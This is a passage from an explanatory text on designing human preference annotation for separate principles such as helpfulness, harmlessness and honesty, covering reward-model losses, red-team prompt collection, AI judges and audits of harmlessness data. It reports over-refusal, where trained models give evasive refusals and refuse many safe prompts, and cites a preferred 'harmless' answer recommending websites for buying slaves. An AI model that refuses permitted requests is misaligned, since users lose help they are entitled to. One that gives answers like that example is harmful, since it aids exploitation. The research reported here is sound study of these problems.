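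The grades and scores matched far more closely than in the studies of chatbot answers that collected them separately. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, compared with 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. But NVIDIA's annotators saw both answers while scoring and gave their preference immediately afterwards, so they could easily keep the two consistent. The researchers also averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, which removed much of the noise. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that scores collected separately would have matched the preferences equally well.

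People don't grade the strength of their preferences very consistently. When one Microsoft assessor said a page was "definitely" better, another assessor said the same only about 19% of the time. But the second assessor still preferred that page 84% of the time, compared with 72% when the first assessor expressed an ordinary preference. A strong preference is therefore a fairly good sign that other people will prefer the same page.

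There are several ways to train a reward model on these grades. Let d be the reward for the preferred answer minus the reward for the other, m the grade from 1 to 3, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. NVIDIA's researchers tried three losses:

plain loss = −log σ(d)

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

weighted loss = −m log σ(d)

If the reward model already puts the preferred answer ahead by 1.5, the losses are:

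| Grade | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Better (2) | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Much better (3) | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

The plain loss does not use the annotators' grade of how much better one answer is. Under the margin loss, which Meta had introduced for Llama 2, a reward gap of 1.5 between the two answers is too small if one is much better, so training strongly widens it. This assumes that one step on the annotators' scale corresponds to one unit of reward. The weighted loss makes the model learn three times as much from a "much better" pair as from a "slightly better" one, without setting a target for the gap.

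The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts. Each prompt comes with two responses, one of which the benchmark's creators had labelled as better.

| Training data and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted loss | 92.7% |
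| Helpfulness scores first, then comparisons with weighted loss | 93.7% |

Scores and graded comparisons did about equally well. The 0.3-point difference between them is too small to mean much on a test of this size. The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses everything annotators recorded. Using both formats worked best, which suggests that each provides information the other lacks.

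However, which method does better depends on the kind of question. On maths and coding tasks, where one response is correct and the other isn't, comparisons with the plain loss reached 97.9%, while scores reached 95.8%. On the hardest chat questions, where both responses may be reasonable, comparisons with the plain loss reached 80.3%, while scores reached 84.2%.

Annotators had also explained their preferences in writing, but these explanations didn't help when the researchers trained models to read both answers and state which was better. Models that first wrote an explanation were right 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for models trained to give only the choice. The researchers warn that more structured explanations or a larger dataset might give a different result.

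Collecting both formats adds little reading, because the annotator has already read both answers and only has to give a few more judgements. Getting grades reliable enough to train on was harder. Kappa for the raw grades was only 0.49, even though three to five people had judged most pairs. The researchers left out about 10% of the pairs because the annotators disagreed too widely, and another 22% because the average preference was close to zero. Kappa for the remaining pairs was 0.88, but selecting pairs on which people agree is bound to raise agreement, so this figure describes the cleaned dataset better than how well people grade.

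## How annotation is aimed at one principle

The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study judged answers for "quality" and had to decide for themselves what that meant. A developer who wants data about harmlessness alone needs a narrower task. The developer can narrow it by choosing four things: the prompts annotators work on, the outputs they see, the question they answer, and how a reward model learns from their judgements.

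Suppose the user with the sore throat now writes, "I still have some antibiotics from last winter. How many should I take a day?" One answer, the schedule, tells him how many tablets to take and when, and suggests taking them with food. The other, the refusal, tells him not to take them and to see a doctor if he gets worse. The schedule does more of what he asked, but the refusal is less likely to harm him.

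### Prompts that put the principle at stake

The original prompt about the sore throat didn't mention antibiotics. Most answers to it would recommend rest and fluids, so comparing them would mostly show which was clearer or more thorough. The new prompt makes a harmful answer more likely, so comparing answers to it shows much more about harmlessness.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate data for two principles, helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowd workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they deliberately tried to provoke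 bad behaviour, a practice developers call red teaming. They might ask for help with a bank robbery, for example, and they picked the more harmful response. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Meta likewise had annotators write their own prompts for Llama 2, and in its safety guidelines it asked them to concentrate on adversarial ones. DeepMind gave more specific instructions for Sparrow, a chat model that looks up information. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for the model and had people try to make it break one rule at a time. Someone told only to provoke "something harmful" can keep returning to whichever kind of harm is easiest to provoke, so assigning a rule spreads the attacks more evenly.

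Prompts also become less useful as the model improves. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small chat model at Peking University in three rounds, each with new annotation. In the first round, they mostly used prompts from public safety datasets. The model learned to handle most of these, so from the second round the researchers attacked it themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Once a model reliably refuses to recommend old antibiotics, comparing its responses to that prompt no longer tests harmlessness.

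### Outputs that differ on the principle

Even with a good prompt, both answers may recommend the tablets. The annotator can still pick the one with the lower dose, but she can't give the reward model an example of a safe answer.

To get more varied pairs, Meta took the two answers from different versions of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Touvron and colleagues report how the pairs in the safety data turned out:

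| Answers in the pair | Share of safety data |
|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other answer unsafe | 18% |
| Both safe | 47% |
| Both unsafe | 35% |

About 44% of the individual answers were therefore unsafe. If the safety of one answer were independent of the other's, about 49% of pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer (2 × 0.44 × 0.56). Only 18% of the recorded pairs did, so two answers to the same prompt tended to be safe or unsafe together. The true share of mixed pairs was probably slightly higher, because Meta left out those in which the annotator preferred the unsafe answer. The researchers assumed that people would also find the safer answer better, so they decided in advance which principle should take priority when the two conflict.

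Mixed pairs also become rarer as a model improves. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% for the original model to 2.5% after three rounds. If answers were independent, mixed pairs would fall from about 50% of all pairs to 5%, though Meta's figures suggest both percentages would be lower in practice. A developer who keeps using the same prompts therefore pays for more and more comparisons between two acceptable answers.

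Because Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful response, its reward model was trained on many examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to dangerous requests. Suppose a worker chose a dosing schedule over a refusal. The conversation then went on as if the model had given the schedule, and the worker might ask whether doubling the dose would work faster. After a few such turns, both responses continued a conversation that had already gone wrong.

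As a result, the model could get a very good harmlessness score with a reply such as "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues report that many earlier versions gave the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised other developers to have workers mainly choose the better response.

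In early trials, Anthropic asked workers to pick the least harmful response while also trying to provoke harm. Some found this confusing and made mistakes. One remedy would be to have one person write the attack and another judge the answers.

### Asking about one principle alone

An annotator asked which of two answers is "better" has to judge how helpful and how harmful each one is, then decide how much each quality matters. Two annotators could agree that one answer is both more helpful and more dangerous, yet choose differently. If the developer asks only about harm, annotators don't have to make that trade-off.

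Developers have arranged this in different ways:

| Project | What annotators judged | How the principles were kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | The more helpful or the more harmful of two responses | Different conversations for each principle |
| Llama 2 | The better of two responses, and whether each was safe | Separate prompts and guidelines |
| Safe RLHF | Two rankings of the same responses | A separate question for each principle |
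| Sparrow | Whether the model had broken a rule | A separate question for each rule |

Touvron and colleagues explain that separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety let them give annotators more specific instructions. Detailed directions for making a bomb could count as helpful under the first set but would be unsafe under the second. Dai and colleagues make the same point with the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Annotators should rank the answer that complies higher for helpfulness, because it is more complete and better organised, and the answer that refuses and warns of the legal consequences higher for harmlessness.

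Using the same pair for both questions gives annotators less to read and shows directly where the principles conflict. But one judgement may affect the other. An annotator who has just marked the schedule as dangerous may be reluctant to call it more helpful. Anthropic avoided this by using different conversations for each question, but then nobody judged the same pair on both questions.

A single principle can still be broad. Glaese and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on one general rule against harm (0.37). This is probably because an annotator has to estimate what might happen to the user to answer "Is this harmful?", but only has to read the AI's answer to judge "Does this recommend medicine left over from an earlier illness?"

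Specific rules, though, cover only the problems that somebody thought of. An answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller doesn't break a rule about leftover antibiotics, so an annotator who checks only that rule will pass it. A developer can use specific rules for known problems and a general question for the rest, although people will agree less often on the general question.

Small changes to the question can also change which model appears safer. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowd workers to prefer thoughtfully harmless responses over evasive ones. The researchers suspect this lowered the scores of a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and raised those of one trained only for helpfulness. A curt refusal to discuss the antibiotics could do well under the earlier instruction, but workers following the new one should prefer an answer that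 explains the danger.

### Honesty is harder to isolate

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. The researchers didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have noticed by opening them.

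The effect on the reward model was mixed. On a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored the right response higher 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that other researchers had reported for people. But its three most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one response the AI admits it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent response much higher.

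That example was a hard test, because people at Anthropic had written both responses and the reward model had learned only from text written by models. Training language models with the reward model also improved their results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only for large models. So mentioning honesty may have helped a little. Still, Bai and colleagues doubted that human feedback was the best way to teach honesty, since many ways of establishing the truth don't rely on anyone's opinion.

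An annotator asked only "Which answer is more honest?" wouldn't have to weigh honesty against helpfulness, but she would still need to know the facts, such as how many electors there are. She can often recognize a harmful answer from the text alone. References such as those WebGPT provides make accuracy easier to judge.

### Separate reward models

If a developer combines careful judgements about each principle in one dataset, the reward model has to learn which principle applies to which prompt. Training on one principle alone doesn't work well either. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind did far worse than random guessing on the other.

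A reward model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would be right about half the time. One trained only on helpfulness does worse because it has learned to reward compliance, so it consistently prefers the schedule to the refusal. Training on both kinds of data fixed this, and uneven mixtures hurt large models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its original weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model but only 1.5% for their largest. A capable enough reward model can apparently learn to recognise dangerous requests and score them by a different standard.

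Meta trained two reward models anyway and tested each on both kinds of comparison:

| | Accuracy on safety pairs | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness reward model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did best on their own principle, but the helpfulness model was almost as good on safety. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Meta had mixed some safety data into the helpfulness model's training. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that Touvron and colleagues also tested, shows the reversal again, with 67% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 34% on the harmlessness ones.

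The averages also understate the benefit of a separate safety model. On pairs where annotators had rated one answer significantly better for safety, the safety model made mistakes 5.7% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. Wrong rewards do the most damage on these pairs. Separate reward models can still share some data, since Meta's safety model benefited from having 10% helpfulness data, especially for comparing two safe answers.

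DeepMind trained one classifier for Sparrow's 23 rules instead of a separate model for each. The classifier reads a rule along with the conversation and estimates whether Sparrow broke it. Glaese and colleagues measured the classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable answer. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier reached 0.85 with specific rules and 0.77 with the general rule against harm, so the specific rules were easier for the classifier as well as for the annotators.

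Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Comparisons alone would leave the cost model without a meaningful zero, as they do for any reward model. The researchers therefore also used annotators' labels of each answer as safe or unsafe. The training loss for the cost model has two parts:

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

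C is the cost the model assigns to an answer, "worse" is the answer annotators ranked as more harmful, and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to assign the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. In the first round, the cost model ordered 74% of pairs correctly and correctly classified 96% of answers as safe or unsafe.

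The comparisons were useful even though the labels already identified which answers were unsafe. When the researchers used a plain safety classifier as the training signal instead, following Sparrow's approach, harmlessness improved much less. Comparisons record which of two dangerous answers is worse, even when both have the same label, so the model can still be rewarded for giving the less dangerous one.

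### Putting the principles back together

Separate scores still have to lead to one choice. The simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward, after multiplying the cost by a weight λ:

score = reward − λ × cost

With some invented values for the two answers about antibiotics, the winner depends on the weight:

| | Reward | Cost | Score if λ = 0.2 | Score if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
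| Refusal | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The refusal scores higher whenever λ is above 0.6. The developer now makes the trade-off by setting this weight, so annotators no longer have to. Everyone can see the weight, and the developer can change it without collecting new comparisons.

However, it is difficult to choose a fixed weight in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one principle but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than a weight that changed during training. In Safe RLHF, the weight, λ, rises when answers are too harmful on average and falls when they are safe enough, so training focuses more on helpfulness once the model meets the safety limit. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

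After three rounds, human evaluators' preferences implied that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The original was a weak model that often gave harmful answers, so it had a lot of room to improve on both.

### Whether separate questions raise agreement

Safe RLHF provides the most direct comparison between asking about one principle at a time and asking for an overall preference. The researchers had crowd workers relabel the answers from the first round in the conventional way, giving only one overall preference for each pair.

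| Question | Agreement between workers | Corrected for chance (if chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which answer is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Which answer is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The explanation that workers weigh the principles differently fits these figures. Suppose workers agree 69% of the time when both principles favour the same answer, and no more often than chance when the principles conflict. Conflicts in about 39% of pairs would then bring overall agreement down to 61.65%. That share seems possible for a dataset built around dangerous prompts, but the calculation can't confirm the explanation because it assumes the explanation is right.

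The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. Dai and colleagues describe the overall preference as the only difference in labelling, but the single question also drops one of the two rankings, and ranking a pair twice gives a worker more reason to read it closely. Under the two-question scheme, workers first checked every answer against 14 categories of potential harm and called it safe only if it passed them all. If the workers giving one overall preference skipped this check, or took it less seriously, that would explain part of the gap too.

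A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each person one question about the same pairs of outputs: which is more helpful, which is safer, or which is better. Everyone would get the same amount of guidance and no preliminary checks. If people still agreed more on helpfulness and safety than on which output was better, the question itself would be the likely reason.

Other results from Safe RLHF also favor separate questions. The researchers inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of those collected with separate questions, but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. This suggests that separate questions brought workers closer to the researchers' standard, though answers to narrow questions are also easier to approve. Training on the overall preferences made the model considerably more helpful but much less harmless than Safe RLHF did. The training method changed along with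 the labels, however, so the labels alone may not explain the difference.

Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, so higher agreement and higher approval together are more persuasive than either alone. It is reasonable to expect that separating principles makes annotation more consistent, but Safe RLHF's gap of five to seven percentage points is a poor estimate of how much the question itself contributes.

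### How many criteria fit on one screen

Even when annotators have already read both answers, there is a practical limit to how many principles they can be asked about at once. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ran into this limit while collecting judgements of AI-generated images of streets and squares with 30 community organisations in Montreal. Participants suggested 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, which the project gradually reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

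In pilot trials, people judged pairs of images on all six criteria. They found this difficult, felt they were making less progress, and became less engaged with the images. The researchers then showed three randomly chosen criteria with each pair, which worked better. For each criterion, people moved a slider towards the image they preferred or left it in the middle.

This was an uncontrolled pilot, and mental effort was only part of the problem. Six sliders also left less room for the images, so people had trouble seeing details. An annotator might manage four questions comfortably when comparing two paragraphs of text but struggle with two when comparing long reports. DeepMind set a similar limit when people reviewed Sparrow's conversations, showing them at most five of the 23 rules per conversation to avoid tiring them.

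If annotators see three of six criteria, chosen at random, they judge each criterion on only half the pairs of outputs, so the project needs twice as many pairs to get as many judgements per criterion as showing all six would give. Any two criteria, such as safety and invitingness, appear together on only one pair in five. That makes it harder to learn how often they conflict, which a developer needs to know before deciding how to weigh them.

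The Montreal researchers also lost some of the detail they had collected. They asked people about separate principles, but to train the image model they combined the judgements by majority vote into one preferred image per pair. An image can win this vote by being slightly more comfortable and inviting, even if it looks much less safe.

When people later compared images from the trained model with those from the original, 700 judgements favoured the trained model, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100 were neutral. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) argues that cities should treat the neutral answers as a sign of unsettled values and discuss them, instead of forcing a choice. Some people may have answered neutrally because the images looked equally good. In either case, forcing a choice would have recorded a preference that people didn't have.

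### Writing towards a principle

Annotators can also write demonstrations with one principle in mind. For Llama 2, they wrote both the prompts and the answers, some to show helpfulness and others to show safety. In a helpfulness example, the user wants a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements, and the annotator writes one. In a safety example, the user asks the model to insult him brutally and swear at him, and the annotator politely refuses and suggests constructive feedback instead.

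Focus on a principle therefore comes from the instructions and the choice of prompts, not from ranking. For the antibiotics prompt, a developer could tell writers to explain why leftover tablets are dangerous and what would relieve the pain. The resulting demonstration would contain the explanation and advice that the refusal lacks, which Anthropic found hard to get from comparisons of harmful responses. LIMA's safety results suggest that even a few such examples may have some effect.

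Ranking has an advantage when principles conflict, because annotators can judge each principle separately. A demonstration is one text, so its writer has to settle the conflict herself. Meta's annotator refused to insult a user who asked for it, deciding that avoiding abusive language mattered more than doing what he wanted. Another writer might have made a few harmless jokes. The text doesn't record how helpful or harmful its writer thought each option was. Annotators could instead rank the refusal and the jokes twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the developer could decide later how to combine the rankings.

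A language model can also do the targeted writing. In Constitutional AI, it answers a red-team prompt, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and revises it. The researchers collected four revisions for each prompt and fine-tuned a model to imitate them, so the revisions served as demonstrations aimed at harmlessness. This model was more harmless than one trained on human comparisons for helpfulness, but less harmless than one trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either.

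### Written principles and AI judges

Anthropic also used written principles to judge answers. It gave a model two answers and a principle, and the model chose the answer that fit the principle better. These choices replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

An AI judge makes it much easier to change focus. If the principle says only to choose the less harmful answer, the judge picks the refusal over the schedule. If the developer wants thoughtful refusals, she can add that the answer should explain the danger, then have the judge label every pair again. With human annotators, she would have to write new guidelines, retrain the annotators and pay for all the comparisons a second time.

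A written principle also becomes a public record of what the developer wanted. When Anthropic let crowd workers interpret helpfulness and harm in their own way, nobody wrote down the standard they used. But a written principle still needs interpreting, and a single AI judge applies its own interpretation to every pair. If it classifies any mention of a drug as harmful, it will repeat that mistake thousands of times.

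For *RMB*, a set of tests for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of helpfulness or harmlessness and had it list five key features of a good answer to each prompt. It then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how well it met them. Three people compared pairs from the test set and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

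The same people agreed with the labels in RewardBench, an older set of tests, 89.1% of the time on harmlessness. RewardBench mostly checks whether an answer refuses a dangerous request, which is easy to see. The newer tests also cover which of two harmless answers is better. Someone who mentions self-harm, for example, needs care as well as a refusal to give instructions. The lower agreement may therefore come from asking a more useful question, as with the general rule for Sparrow.

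A model that judges one principle well may not judge another as well. On these tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the better answer 84% of the time for helpfulness and 76% for harmlessness, while GPT-4o scored 81–82% on both. These models date from 2024, and the labels came from another version of GPT-4, which may have given GPT-4o an advantage. Developers should still check a newer judge's agreement with people separately for each principle before relying on it.

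Lists of key features are a simple kind of rubric, a set of points for judging answers to one prompt. A rubric for the antibiotics question might look like this:

| A good answer | Schedule | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to take the leftover tablets | No | Yes |
| Explains why they could be harmful or useless | No | No |
| Says when to see a doctor | No | Yes |
| Suggests a safe way to relieve the pain | No | No |

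The refusal wins, as it would in a comparison for harmlessness, but it covers only two of the rubric's four points. Training can therefore favor an answer that is better than either of these. Someone still has to choose the points and decide whether the first should count for more than the others.

People's rankings can help with writing rubrics. The 2026 project on research reports used its experts' preferences to learn how to write a rubric for each query. The experts only had to pick the better report, and the rubrics could then be tested by checking whether they gave higher scores to the reports the experts had picked.

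## What annotators do with a stated principle

A principle that developers write into annotators' instructions affects the model only if annotators' choices follow it. Researchers have tested whether they do by examining which answers annotators preferred in finished datasets. Much of this work concerns Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. For the harmlessness part, crowd workers picked the more harmful of two responses, using their own idea of harm.

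### Where principles leave the choice open

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the word "discretion" for the freedom annotators have to decide which answer is better. They borrow it from law, where judges must rule on cases that the law doesn't clearly settle. To measure discretion, they take a list of principles and work out which of two answers each principle favours, if either. There are three possible results:

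| Result | What the principles favour | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one favours an answer, and none favours the other | Nothing |
| Conflict | Some favour one answer, some the other | Which principles matter more |
| Indifference | None favours either answer | Everything, with no guidance |

The principles "be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict on the question about leftover antibiotics, because "be helpful" favours the dosing schedule and "avoid harm" favours the refusal. Annotators would be indifferent between two refusals that differ only in word order.

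Even a single rule can leave room for discretion. In an exchange from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for his résumé to get a job as a lawyer. The model keeps misunderstanding him, and he eventually agrees that his résumé is bad. One response asks whether it is bad because he hasn't done the things he claimed, while the other asks what is wrong with it and offers to help fix it.

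Suppose two annotators both follow the rule "choose the less harmful response". The first thinks of the man's future clients. He has said he wants to lie, so she sees the offer to fix his résumé as an offer to help with fraud, and she ranks the question first. The second notices that the offer doesn't promise to invent anything, and that fixing a résumé could mean describing his real skills better. She also thinks the question sounds like an accusation and may drive him to get help elsewhere, so she ranks the offer first.

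Both annotators have read the responses correctly and applied the rule, but one judges a response by how the user will probably use it and the other by what it offers. The rule doesn't specify which of these to judge by. The dataset's annotator chose the question. When Buyl and colleagues showed the pair to AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the question, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

### How often choices go against the principles

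Buyl and colleagues applied their method to 2,354 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to draw up principles for a model, and had GPT-4o label which answer in each pair better followed each principle.

The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. In the consensus cases, where annotators should have had nothing to decide, the researchers counted how often the choice went against the principles:

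| Who chose | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked about helpfulness | – | 20.0% |
| People, asked about safety | – | 14.0% |
| Reward models the researchers trained on the data | 22–23% | 13–14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's low figures mean little because they compare the model with its own judgements. The researchers call people's choices against the consensus arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. In the Peking University data, people went against the consensus more often when asked only about helpfulness, presumably because most of the principles concern other things. A consensus can also rest on a single principle. If only the principle against a human-like identity applies,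 preferring the reply that sounds slightly more human counts as arbitrary.

Still, 28.9% is a lot when tossing a coin would give 50%. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data went against the consensus less often than the people who labelled that data, as one would expect if some of the human choices were random mistakes that averaged out in training.

When principles conflict, the annotator's choice shows which one she put first. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to compare principles instead of answers, and calculated a weight for each principle from these choices. If one principle's weight is 1 higher than another's, annotators side with it 73% of the time. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest weights. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech were near the bottom. Annotators told to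 look for harm should produce roughly this order, so the instruction shaped the data, although no principle won every conflict.

AI judges ordered the principles differently from human annotators. The researchers measured the difference between two orders as the share of pairs of principles that are reversed, which is 0% for identical orders and about 50% for unrelated ones. On Anthropic's data, the researchers' reward models differed from the human order by 14–21%, GPT-4o by 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 37% and DeepSeek-V3 by 53%. On the Peking University data, DeepSeek-V3 differed by only 16%. A developer who replaces annotators with an AI judge can therefore change which principles take priority, even while keeping the same principles. The models tested date from 2024, but the risk is not specific to them.

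The researchers also used the reward models to train small language models, but this did not bring the models' priorities closer to people's. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was 69% before training and 71% after. This is weak evidence that the annotators' priorities were lost, because the researchers measured the difference by asking the model to choose between two answers, while the training had changed how it writes answers.

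### What the "harmless" answers contained

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the same Anthropic data by reading it. They took a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations that crowd workers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
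| Unhelpful: the answer is harmless only because the model failed to give a proper one | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model does what the user wanted or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

In one unhelpful example, a user asks for a list of perverse words and gets placeholder text. In a harmful one, a user wants to pay an undocumented worker off the books, and the model recommends websites for buying slaves.

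Workers who preferred a harmful answer may still have chosen well, because both responses may have been harmful. The auditors sorted the preferred answers by what they contained, so the 43.7% mainly shows how bad the model's answers were. Workers can follow the instruction perfectly and still prefer answers that aren't examples of harmless behaviour, though a developer who sees the dataset's name might use them that way.

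The unhelpful answers show a fault in the principle as Anthropic applied it, because workers who consider only harm have good reason to prefer nonsense to a dangerous answer.

Some prompts also had little to do with harm. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. Others asked about violent crimes, but the data contain no severity labels, so training gives all these comparisons equal weight.

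The auditors had to use discretion too. When they annotated 400 conversations a second time, kappa was 0.50, which corresponds to about 70% agreement. In one case, the model said it wouldn't support the Black Lives Matter movement because it wanted less confrontation. One auditor called this harmful and the other acceptable. This kappa measures agreement on the auditors' three categories, not how consistently crowd workers chose between responses.

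The totals changed less between rounds than the individual labels did. The first round had 184 unhelpful answers, 162 harmful ones and 54 acceptable ones, and the second had 183, 170 and 60. The first set adds up to 400 but the second adds up to 413, so at least one figure must be wrong. Acceptable answers would be a small minority on either count.

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models with direct preference optimization. They used either the helpfulness comparisons alone or the whole dataset, then tested the models on safe and unsafe prompts:

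| Model | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness only / whole dataset | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness only / whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 61% | 0.1% / 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 44% | 0.1% / 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 63% | 0.1% / 26% |

The models learned to refuse from the harmlessness data, but did not reliably learn when to refuse. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Some group names, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model can learn to associate the name with danger. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, GPT-2 refused fewer safe prompts (23%), but also fewer unsafe ones (49%). They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the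 responses they counted may be apologies for not understanding. Larger models may learn finer distinctions from the same data.

### Error, unclear prompts and real differences

Reward models usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, checked this in two datasets that included each annotator's separate judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively.

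The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted why people might have disagreed. The main causes were:

| Cause | Kind of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | Taste | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | Taste | 20% | 32% |
| Style in creative writing | Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Taste or background | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
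| Two different ways of refusing | Values | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a request is safe to answer | Values | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | Error | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, which can validly be read in two ways. One answer described the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated the program's command line. Annotators disagreed over safety when someone asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea, and the other listed methods.

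Extra votes are best at correcting errors, but errors account for a minority of these disagreements. The researchers had to infer the causes, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of about 0.59). They were also explaining disagreements about people's overall preferences. Length and headings should matter much less if a developer asks only which answer is less harmful, but a narrower question doesn't clarify an ambiguous prompt or settle whether a request is safe to answer.

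In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators had much more help. Language models wrote a guideline for each pair, describing what would make an answer good in that case. Annotators could also use search engines and AI models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

Annotators regularly came across pairs they couldn't rank with confidence. In some, the responses differed slightly in tone, or people expected different amounts of information or caution. In others, the user had asked a vague question and both responses asked for clarification in different words. If an annotator couldn't decide, the team discarded the pair.

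The researchers also labelled their verified pairs again, using several methods, and compared the results with the original human labels:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance and examples helped a lot, but agreement was still lower on subjective pairs with every method. The people who made the original labels used guidelines and AI tools, which gives similar methods an advantage here.

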